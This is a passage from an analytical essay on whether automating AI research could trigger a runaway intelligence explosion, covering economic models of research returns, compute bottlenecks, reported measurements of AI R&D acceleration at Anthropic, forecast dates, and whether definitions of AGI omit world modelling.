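The assumption that researchers lose nothing by working in parallel is also generous. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* relaxes it with a formula that economists use for research in general:

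(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

- *A* is the efficiency of the software, and the left side is its growth rate.
- *E* is research effort.
- *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.
- *λ* measures how much it helps to add researchers at a given moment.
- *θ* is a constant.

In this notation *r* = *λ*/*β*. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *E* is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate varies with *A*^(*λ*−*β*). The growth rate rises only if *λ* exceeds *β*, which again means that *r* is above 1. A penalty for crowding doesn't change that threshold, but it slows the acceleration. If *λ* = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up the work by only 41%. At *r* = 2 the doublings would then take 12, 10.1 and 8.5 months, and the whole series would last 75 months instead of 41.

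Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, think even this formula gives wrong results for extreme inputs. It contains no hard limit on parallel work, so it implies that an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes. Real researchers must finish one experiment before they can plan the next. The formula comes from studies of whole economies, where research inputs and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it on inputs that grow a thousandfold in a few years.

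They raise a deeper problem with the idea of AI labour. Most models of this kind make AI workers more numerous, but people who talk about an intelligence explosion usually mean that AI gets more intelligent. An infinite number of copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would arguably change very little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the two. In its model, research consists of many tasks, some of which AI can't yet do. Better efficiency gives a laboratory more AI labour from the same chips, while better capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks are complementary, extra copies help less and less while people remain the bottleneck, which only greater capability can remove.

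The simple series assumes that AI does all the research. If an AGI couldn't do some essential part of it, people would still have to do that part, and the AGI's extra copies would spend much of their time waiting for them.

### Estimates of *r*

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess engine whose developers record how many tests they run on proposed changes and how much strength each accepted change adds. Epoch AI used these records to estimate *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The threshold of 1 is only a little more than one standard error above this estimate, so the result is only weak evidence against a runaway.

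Epoch's median estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Each of these estimates rests on a single average growth rate, though, and Epoch gives more weight to its figure for chess. Its estimate for the whole US economy was about 0.25. Research on software seems to yield much higher returns than research in general, which gives some support to the idea that a runaway would start in software.

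More recent estimates lie on both sides of the threshold. Davidson and colleagues use a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. It concludes that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion, but warns that the data are limited and the models stylised.

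Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for language models in two ways and got results that differ on whether a runaway is possible. When they measured research input by the number of published papers, their entire 90% range was above 1, the threshold for a runaway. They also made an estimate from OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. The growth rates they used work out to about a 3.7-fold yearly increase in the company's computing power and a 2.3-fold yearly increase in its staff. Each year, language models needed about a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same performance. If computing power counts for two-thirds of the input and staff for one-third, these figures give an *r* of about 0.96.

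Both measures are flawed because they omit relevant research. A count of papers on language leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. OpenAI's figures leave out the academic research that the company also draws on. Academic inputs probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise *r*, perhaps above 1. Since the estimate may fall above or below 1 depending on how the inputs are counted, we can't use it to determine whether the threshold has been crossed, or will be.

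### Would fixed computing power stop the software loop?

All these estimates have a further weakness as evidence for a runaway driven by software alone. AI researchers need computers for their experiments, and in the past their computing power grew along with their numbers. In a software-only runaway, the number of researchers would explode while the stock of chips stayed the same.

Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter, using a standard model in which labour and computing power can partly replace each other. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input, extra labour alone achieves only a third as much as extra labour and extra chips together, so every estimate of *r* must be divided by three. Even an estimate of 1.9 falls to about 0.6, and all their estimates end up below 1.

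If labour and computing power are *complements*, the obstacle is worse. A bakery with one oven can hire more bakers, but beyond some point they bake no more bread. Economists describe such cases with a parameter *ρ*. When *ρ* is positive, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is negative, the scarce input sets a ceiling. If the two inputs have equal weight today and computing power stays fixed, an unlimited supply of labour can speed up research by at most 2^(−1/*ρ*):

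| *ρ* | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | about 1,000 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −1 | 2 times |

In the second of these, which Tom Davidson discusses in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an unlimited supply of "God-like AIs" would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. The pace would stop rising once AI labour was plentiful, so this would be a single jump and not a runaway. Davidson also quotes Epoch AI's complaint that nobody had a good estimate of how strongly insight and experiments complement each other. The table shows that a small change in that estimate can turn a predicted upheaval into a modest improvement.

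Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to supply one. They collected figures on computing power and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and fitted two models to them. Labour and computing power were substitutes in the model that used total research computing power, but complements in the one that took into account the size of the most advanced AI models.

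The same history can support both results. Suppose a laboratory's computing power grows tenfold, but training a leading model also comes to require ten times as much computing power. The laboratory has ten times the resources for experiments by the first measure, but by the second it can run only the same number of full-size experiments as before. Which measure is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

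Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reported evidence on this in a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). His team found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. If this holds generally, Whitfill and Wu's less hopeful model is the more realistic one, and small experiments would miss the improvements that a runaway most depends on.

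People who expect a runaway can answer that AI researchers might design experiments more carefully and so need fewer of them. They can also argue that the balance between labour and computing power in AI research has already shifted enormously, so if the two were strict complements, one of them should have held up progress by now. This second reply is effective against the model based on total computing power, but much weaker against the model based on full-size experiments, because the number of full-size experiments a laboratory can run has changed far less.

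*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the computing power needed for experiments from that needed to run the AI researchers and to train the next model. A shortage of any of the three could weaken the loop. When chips are scarce, a laboratory that runs more AI researchers has fewer chips left to test their ideas.

Ho and Whitfill propose settling the dispute by experiment. For example, a laboratory could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each group discovers, or check whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The second test needs enough computing power to train a leading model, which very few organisations have. Until someone runs such tests, the evidence favours a large speedup once AI can do AI research, but it is too weak to justify confidence that software improvements alone would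 cause a runaway.

### Beyond software

A shortage of chips would matter less if AI could make more of them. Davidson and colleagues therefore distinguish three feedback loops. In each, AI improves something that AI depends on, which leads to better AI that can make further improvements to it.

| Loop | What AI would do | Main delay | Room for growth in effective compute | Odds that the loop could sustain acceleration by itself | Odds together with the loops above it |
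|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, training data and other techniques | About three months to train a new model | About 13 orders of magnitude | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Design better chips | Many months to make the new chips in quantity | A further 6 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Use robots to build and run chip factories | Years to build a factory | A further 5, and 9 more with solar energy captured in space | 80% | 90% |

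Davidson and colleagues based the odds on their own judgement and set aside human obstacles such as regulation and war, which Chalmers would call defeaters. They also use "intelligence explosion" to cover more than a runaway. They would apply the term to a burst of very fast progress even if progress stopped accelerating once AI had taken over the work.

They are most confident about chip production because it doesn't depend on finding ever-better ideas. If robots can do everything involved in making robots, twice as many robots can build twice as many, at least until raw materials become scarce. Any improvement in the robots would push growth above that rate. For chip technology, they cite historical data in which each doubling of all research inputs led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Doubling mental work alone would lead to fewer, since chip research also needs laboratories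 and equipment, but they think it would probably still lead to more than one.

They expect AI to take over software development first and chip production last, since developers can automate their own work without touching the physical world. Better chips would also make new software improvements possible, so a runaway could still start later even if fixed computing power stalls the software loop. Epoch AI likewise considers accelerating growth much easier to achieve when hardware and software improve together.

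Such a runaway would look very different from the one Vinge imagined, in which the human era ends within days or months. Like the reactor in Chicago, it could grow slowly at first despite a high return at each step, because a chip factory takes years to build. It would also need machines that can work in mines and factories. An AGI without physical skill could run the software loop, and perhaps design chips, but it would need people or separate robots for the loop that Davidson and colleagues consider most likely to accelerate.

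## What has been measured, and what forecasters date

By November 2026 nobody had published evidence of a runaway, in which each gain comes faster than the last. The research nonprofit METR had found that one leading company's models were improving about twice as fast as they used to, but a runaway requires the pace to keep increasing. Most of the earlier figures measure whether AI does a large share of the research, which is different from a runaway.

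### How much of the research AI does

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collect several of these figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August.

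Anthropic describes the 26% as work that its model Claude "leads", and it used its own models to make the ratings. A constant bias in those ratings would not explain most of the rise, but the true level could be well above or below 26%.

Even if the 26% is accurate, it would not measure how fast research is progressing. If Claude did its share instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Research could also go twice as fast without Claude leading any of it, if an assistant made every researcher twice as productive.

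Much also depends on which work people still have to do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions that have no score to improve. The central question of each of two unpublished papers went to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and researchers who had written those papers graded the results as if for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and rented chips for experiments.

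The agents did all the engineering, which surprised the team, since nine of the eleven collaborators who had made predictions expected an endless loop of errors. The research was much worse than the engineering. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that could not have settled much, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An automated reviewer pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. The team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways.

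Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading a machine's work. Anthropic has since released stronger models. More fundamentally, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, nobody outside the companies knows how much of AI progress depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from raising measurable scores, agents with poor judgement could still speed it up a great deal.

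### How fast one company is moving

METR tried to measure the speed of AI research and development at Anthropic. Four of its researchers spent eleven weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR published their findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

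They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main result is that since October 2025 the company's models have climbed this index at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR guessed "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration was due to AI. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast.

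People were still running the research, and most of the speedup came from using the models as assistants, so the work Claude leads accounts for only part of it.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls and interviews, those using its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with the model Claude Mythos 5, the figure had been about half that. These reports are compatible with only a doubling of the pace of progress if computing power matters as much as Ho and Whitfill's calculations assumed. With labour as one-third of research input, a sixfold gain in labour makes research 1.8 times as fast (the cube root of 6), and a twelvefold gain makes it 2.3 times as fast. The match with METR's figure may be a coincidence, since people are poor judges of their own productivity,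 but it shows why engineers can report very large gains even if progress at their laboratory is not running away.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, arguing that revealing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping. Mother Jones adds that METR's access depends on the company's cooperation, which is one reason some critics doubt that METR can act as a check.

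The result also depends on models that the public has never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi notes that the data for released models alone could be read as a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the data points for unreleased models rule out that reading. The difference matters because one very useful tool could produce a single jump without starting a runaway.

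Estimates of the speedup have risen. According to Zvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and its Haiku system card, six weeks later, gave about 1.7. Some of the rise comes from adding newer models to the same graph, so it does not show that progress sped up that much within weeks.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's formal verdict was milder. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold.

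### Does the speedup feed itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, estimates how strong the feedback would have to be for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no more people or chips. They estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports since the launch of coding agents, they put the actual gain per point at around 9%.

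Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms is estimated to add about 4.5 points to the index. If each point raises research productivity by 15%, research becomes about 1.9 times as productive, nearly matching the gain in efficiency. At 9% a point, it becomes only 1.5 times as productive, and the next doubling, which is harder to find, takes longer than the last unless the company adds people or chips.

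Cunningham and his co-authors call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and note that the 9% has been rising. The staff reports at Anthropic give a rough idea of how close the threshold may be. The index has to rise by about five points for productivity to double at 15% a point, or by about eight at 9% a point. If Anthropic's best internal model were less than five points above Mythos 5, the company would be over the threshold according to those reports. But informal polls are a weak basis for such a conclusion, and Anthropic's index may not have the same scale as Epoch's.

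Chan and colleagues likewise wrote in September that the gains had not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it. They use that term for years of progress compressed into months or less. Cunningham and his co-authors use it more strictly, only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that most valuable work requires. Even a loop above the threshold might accelerate only the narrow ones. The best evidence for such a split comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that the tasks AI systems there can complete in real research are far shorter than benchmark trends imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI finishes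 80% of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than on forecasters' curves. He thinks benchmarks mislead because tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong are tidier than most real work.

Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, while METR's report covers only Anthropic. Naam and METR could both be right if Anthropic is ahead, or if scores on well-specified tests are rising faster than performance on messy work. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues fits the second explanation, since their agents excelled at the engineering but failed at the judgement.

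The work that people still do might also stop the loop. The Decoder reported earlier in the year that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This is probably the most important disagreement in the dispute, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of it.

Other companies describe a similar loop but give less evidence. *2027*, a personal blog by The Random Archivist, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on October 28 that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases. It also reports that in November OpenAI rated a model called Astra 6.2 "High" for AI self-improvement. That rating, if reported correctly, describes what the model can do and doesn't establish how fast AI is progressing.

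### What the forecasts date

METR's report led several forecasters to move their dates earlier. The headlines were about an intelligence explosion in 2027, but the forecasts behind them are about something more specific.

Part of the confusion comes from the term "recursive self-improvement". In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill observed that some people use it for any feedback from AI to better AI, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for improvement without people. Recursive self-improvement began years ago in the first sense but had not begun in the last sense as of October 2026.

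The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, avoids some of this by forecasting dates for named milestones. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an AI company reaches the *Automated Coder* milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It reaches the *Superhuman AI Researcher* milestone roughly when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats superintelligence as a separate milestone.

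In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Such a system would be close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call Recursive AI, which need not be an AGI. A forecast titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" therefore dates the event that its authors expect to lead to superintelligence, rather than AGI or superintelligence itself.

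The group's dates have moved later and then earlier. In spring 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median estimate for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. At the end of 2025, a new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

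The new model gave later dates largely because its makers expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated, and METR's report estimates how much AI is helping now. The group reckons that if AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast, this speedup is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Because the forecast is sensitive to this speedup, the date could move later again if METR's estimate turned out to be too high.

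The group's favourite method, used in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), is to take the speedup that AI gives software engineers, subtract 1, and extrapolate the growth of the remainder. The result is sensitive to the growth rate. In an invented example, engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, so the remainder is 0.5. Three doublings raise it to 4, which is a speedup of 5. This takes a year and a half if the remainder doubles every six months, but three years if it doubles every twelve. A forecaster with a few noisy surveys can hardly tell those two rates apart.

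Other forecasters are less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Such projects are far longer than the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had time for, but automating them would not make an AI a general intelligence.

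Forecasts that do use the word "general" also differ. The forecasting site Metaculus has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about the "first general AI system". A weakly general system must hold a conversation well enough to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do school-level mathematics and explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The first general system must pass a harder Turing test and exams in many subjects, solve programming problems, and direct a robot to assemble a model car. Forecasters on the site have expected the second system several years after the first, so a person who quotes one of these dates as "when AGI arrives" is also choosing, perhaps without noticing, whether AGI must be able to direct a robot.

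Even experts' forecasts depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is made of tasks.

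The table sets the milestones beside the two terms:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | AGI? | Singularity in Vinge's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company values AI coders above all its human ones | Mid-2028 | No | No |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Automated researchers beat the best human ones working without AI | 2027 | Not necessarily | In one field only |
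| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Yes, and more | Yes |
| Kurzweil, human-level AI | Computers reach human-level intelligence | 2029 | Yes | Not yet |
| Kurzweil, Singularity | Change becomes so fast that it transforms human life | Around 2045 | It comes earlier | He uses another sense |
| Vinge, 1993 | Technology creates greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Not required | Yes |

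### How long from one to the other

Kurzweil forecasts the Singularity sixteen years after AGI, so he treats them as separate events, though he uses "Singularity" in his own sense.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts about the interval more directly in 2012 and 2013. They asked the experts to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to estimate how soon machines would greatly surpass everyone in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The typical expert therefore thought superintelligence was very unlikely to arrive within two years of something like AGI.

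In 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers a similar question about the period after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better" than people at all professions within thirty years of that point, and an 80% chance that technological progress would have sped up dramatically. This interval starts later than Müller and Bostrom's, because machines that beat people at every task are already beyond AGI and meet Vinge's definition. The answers therefore concern the time from the Singularity to superintelligence.

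These experts answered before current models existed, and some recent forecasts leave far less time. The *AI 2027* scenario allowed about a year for the takeoff to superintelligence. Mother Jones quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but she also called for far more and better evidence. Paul Christiano, once known for expecting a gradual transition, now sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

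Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI did all the research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half, provided *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held the process back. Economists disagree about whether *r* is above 1 and would stay there when chips are scarce. People who think so will expect a shorter interval, so forecasts of the interval are mostly judgements about *r* and add little independent evidence.

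Even the short forecasts, though, leave some time between the stages of change, and the forecasters who expect the fastest change separate those stages most carefully.

### Vinge's window

Vinge's 1993 essay set two deadlines. The first was for people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. GPT-4, the best-known model of that year, reached 27% on the AGI Score. It is fairer to say that Vinge was wrong about 2023 than to argue that the means already existed in the methods companies have since scaled up, because almost nothing could have counted against his prediction on that reading.

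The second deadline is the window from 2005 to 2030, which has about four years left. If the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 and superintelligence follows within a year or two, Vinge will have been right with time to spare. If both of Kurzweil's dates are right, human-level machines will have existed for about a year when the window closes, and the Singularity, in his own sense, will still be fifteen years away. Vinge could still be right in that case, because a human-level machine that kept improving might surpass human intelligence in its first year. If the AI Impacts date of 2047 is right, Vinge will have been wrong by about 17 years.

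Vinge's window has therefore not yet passed, and it now matches what some full-time forecasters expect. His claims about speed have much less support. He pictured runaway progress transforming the world within a month or two, whereas Anthropic, with the help of its best models, has made about two years of progress in one year.

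## Whether definitions of AGI leave out world modelling

Vinge expected machines to speed up progress by simulating the world faster than people can. Most definitions of AGI never mention simulation, and a critic could object to this for two quite different reasons. One objection, the *mechanism complaint*, is about what a system has inside it:

1. A system cannot be generally intelligent without a world model.
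2. Definitions of AGI do not require a system to have one.
3. A system could therefore meet the definition without being generally intelligent.

The other, the *human-bar complaint*, is about how well and how fast the system simulates:

1. Vinge's argument needs machines that simulate the world much faster than people do, and accurately enough to replace real trials.
2. A system can meet most definitions of AGI by matching people.
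3. An AGI might therefore simulate the world no faster or better than a person does, and its arrival would not cause the speedup that Vinge expected.

Leaving world models out of a definition of AGI and setting its bar at the human level are separate problems, so fixing one would not fix the other. For example, a definition could demand superhuman results without mentioning world models.

### Where world models enter the AGI Score

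The AGI Score is the easiest definition to check, because Hendrycks and colleagues published its tasks and their weights. Their list of barriers to AGI includes Meta's attempts to build world models with intuitive physics, an everyday grasp of how objects behave, and they say their video anomaly detection task represents this challenge. They also connect spatial navigation, a working-memory task, with a core goal of World Labs, AI researcher Fei-Fei Li's startup.

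In the video task, a system watches a short clip and judges whether anything in it is anomalous or physically implausible. To pass, it must score over 85% on IntPhys 2, a benchmark from Meta. The task has no weight of its own, but is one of five under visual perception, along with recognising images, captioning images, captioning clips and spotting what is wrong with an image. A system gets two points out of 100 for mastering at least one of the five and four points for mastering them all. A system that has mastered the other four therefore loses two points if it fails the video task, while one that has also failed at captioning loses nothing more.

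Spatial navigation is worth one point, so a system that failed both tasks but did everything else perfectly would score 97%. It would not be an AGI, because the definition requires 100%, but in practice people may settle for less. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, ask when a company will release a model that scores above 95%. Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives even odds that this will happen by the end of 2028. A model could score above 95% without being able to tell a possible scene from an impossible one.

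GPT-5 got two of the four points for perception and one of the four for visual working memory, which includes spatial navigation. The published results don't break these points down by task, but GPT-5 probably got none of them for modelling the world. Khoja and Hiscott report that it scored 59.7% on MindCube, a test of spatial navigation, whereas the definition requires over 90% on a version of that test. They also wrote in October 2025 that the best models did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys 2.

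Other tasks besides these two involve predicting what will happen. Hendrycks and colleagues define planning as mentally mapping out the steps from a starting state to a desired future state, which is world simulation. The table adds planning and three other abilities that seem to need some prediction of how things or people will behave. The choice of abilities is a matter of judgement.

| Ability | Example | Points available | GPT-5 |
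|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Decide whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 2 | 2 |
| Theory of mind | Decide whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 2 | 2 |
| Planning | Work out how to stack blocks in a required order | 1 | 1 |
| Visual reasoning | Choose the path a zip must follow to close a suitcase | 2 | 0 |
| Video anomaly detection | Judge whether an animated scene is physically possible | 2, if the system passes the other perception tasks | Probably 0 |
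| Spatial navigation | Facing the kitchen window, say whether the stove is to the left, to the right or behind | 1 | Probably 0 |
| **Total** | | **10** | **Probably 5** |

GPT-5 earned all five points available through text and probably none of the five that need pictures or video. A perfect AGI Score requires a fair amount of world modelling, so this definition doesn't leave it out. A critic could fairly say that the definition gives world modelling little weight, since a system could fail everything in the table and still score 90%.

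### Predicting words and predicting the world

GPT-5's five points raise the harder question of whether a system can answer such questions in words without modelling the world at all. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, argues that it can in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025). People reject the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because they know that fridges are bigger than apples. A language model could reject it with a special rule of grammar that lets "the apple" be in "the fridge" but not the other way round. Covering everything people say would take an enormous number of such rules, but a model trained on an enormous amount of text might learn them. It could then reject the sentence without representing the size of either object.

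People who think that language models do learn about the world often cite an experiment with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a model on sequences of legal moves and found that they could work out the position on the board from the model's internal state. Spiegel gives two reasons not to extend this result to the physical world. The moves in an Othello game determine the whole board, but we have no reason to think that a description in words determines a whole kitchen. The Othello model had also learned some rules that don't hold in every game, such as the rule that square B4 is empty unless B4 was played before A4. Training a model to predict the next item in a sequence rewards anything that helps predict it, and shortcuts may be easier to learn than a model of the world behind the sequence.

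Spiegel offers his account of language models as a conjecture, and it depends on what counts as a world model. In the broad sense, any part of a system that predicts what will happen next is a world model, even if it consists of thousands of shortcuts. The shortcuts matter because they are likely to fail in situations unlike the training data. The shortcut about B4, for example, would mislead a player in games that break the usual pattern. Testers can look for such failures by choosing unusual cases, without inspecting the system's internals.

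He objects that the definitions themselves leave out problems that arise in physical reality, such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food. He thinks these problems call for something like a physical world model, but he leaves open whether it must be a formal world model or could be a *value function*, which estimates how good each option is without predicting what would follow from it.

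Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and the sense of touch because they want to measure a mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. They don't assume that an AGI has a body. The only task that tests hand movements in people is moving a computer mouse, and they let the AI use a virtual one.

This is a reasonable choice, since understanding the physical world and acting on it are different abilities. A retired mechanic who has lost the use of her hands still understands cars and can talk an apprentice through a repair. But she probably learned much of what she knows by using her hands, and she may never have put some of it into words. People who can quickly untie a tight knot often can't explain how. A test that uses only words and pictures would reveal little about such knowledge. A definition that leaves out physical tasks can therefore still cover world modelling,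 but it omits many of the problems on which a poor world model would fail.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, propose replacing the term AGI with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). They define SAI as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

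They want a definition to be consistent, to describe something that could exist, and to include a way to measure progress. They think the AGI Score is inconsistent because it wrongly calls human abilities general. They also think it is a mistake to treat the human level as the natural reference point. Systems that improve through self-play or by exploring simulations can surpass people without imitating them, so a benchmark tied to human performance may lead developers to pursue the wrong goal. They compare testing skills one by one to the labour of Sisyphus, because the list of possible skills never ends.

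Their argument for world models starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method works best on every problem. A method does well on some problems because it makes assumptions that suit them. A system that has to learn new tasks quickly in our world should therefore start with strong assumptions about that world, which a world model can supply. A robot that already predicts that an unsupported cup will fall does not have to relearn this for every new task involving a cup.

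A world model also lets a system practise without acting in the real world. If a robot could make 99% of its practice attempts in an accurate world model that ran 1,000 times faster than reality, it would learn a task about 91 times as fast. The robot would then score higher on a measure of learning speed because of its world model, even if the definition of that measure didn't mention world models.

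Goldfeder and colleagues think a world model should predict a compact summary of a future scene, because the physical world is too rich and too random for a system to predict every pixel. A driver following a lorry, for example, predicts the lorry's speed and position but not the movement of every leaf beside the road. They cite Dreamer 4, Genie 2 and LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture as steps in this direction.

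They contrast these designs with language models, which produce text one piece at a time, so one mistake can lead to more. In LeCun's formula, if the chance of an error at each step is *e*, the chance of getting *n* steps right in a row is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With a 1% error rate, a system completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, so it underestimates how often a model that checks its own work will succeed. It also applies to any world model that predicts one step after another. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) likewise finds current world models promising over short periods but still limited in reasoning over long ones.

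Goldfeder and colleagues make this case for world models but add that SAI does not dictate a specific architecture. A system that learned every useful task at superhuman speed would qualify even without a world model. The complaint that definitions leave out mechanism therefore applies to their definition as much as to the ones they want to replace, though they probably would not consider that a fault.

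SAI has other problems as a replacement. Its definition restricts the tasks outside the human domain to those with "utility", a term it leaves others to define. Suppose one system learns new board games in an hour and household chores in a month, while another does the reverse. Nobody can say which has more SAI without first deciding how much games and chores matter. Hendrycks and colleagues had to make the same kind of decision when they chose their weights. The definition also sets no time limit, so a system that needed a century to adapt to each task could meet it, though it would do badly on the measure.

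### Should a definition name a mechanism?

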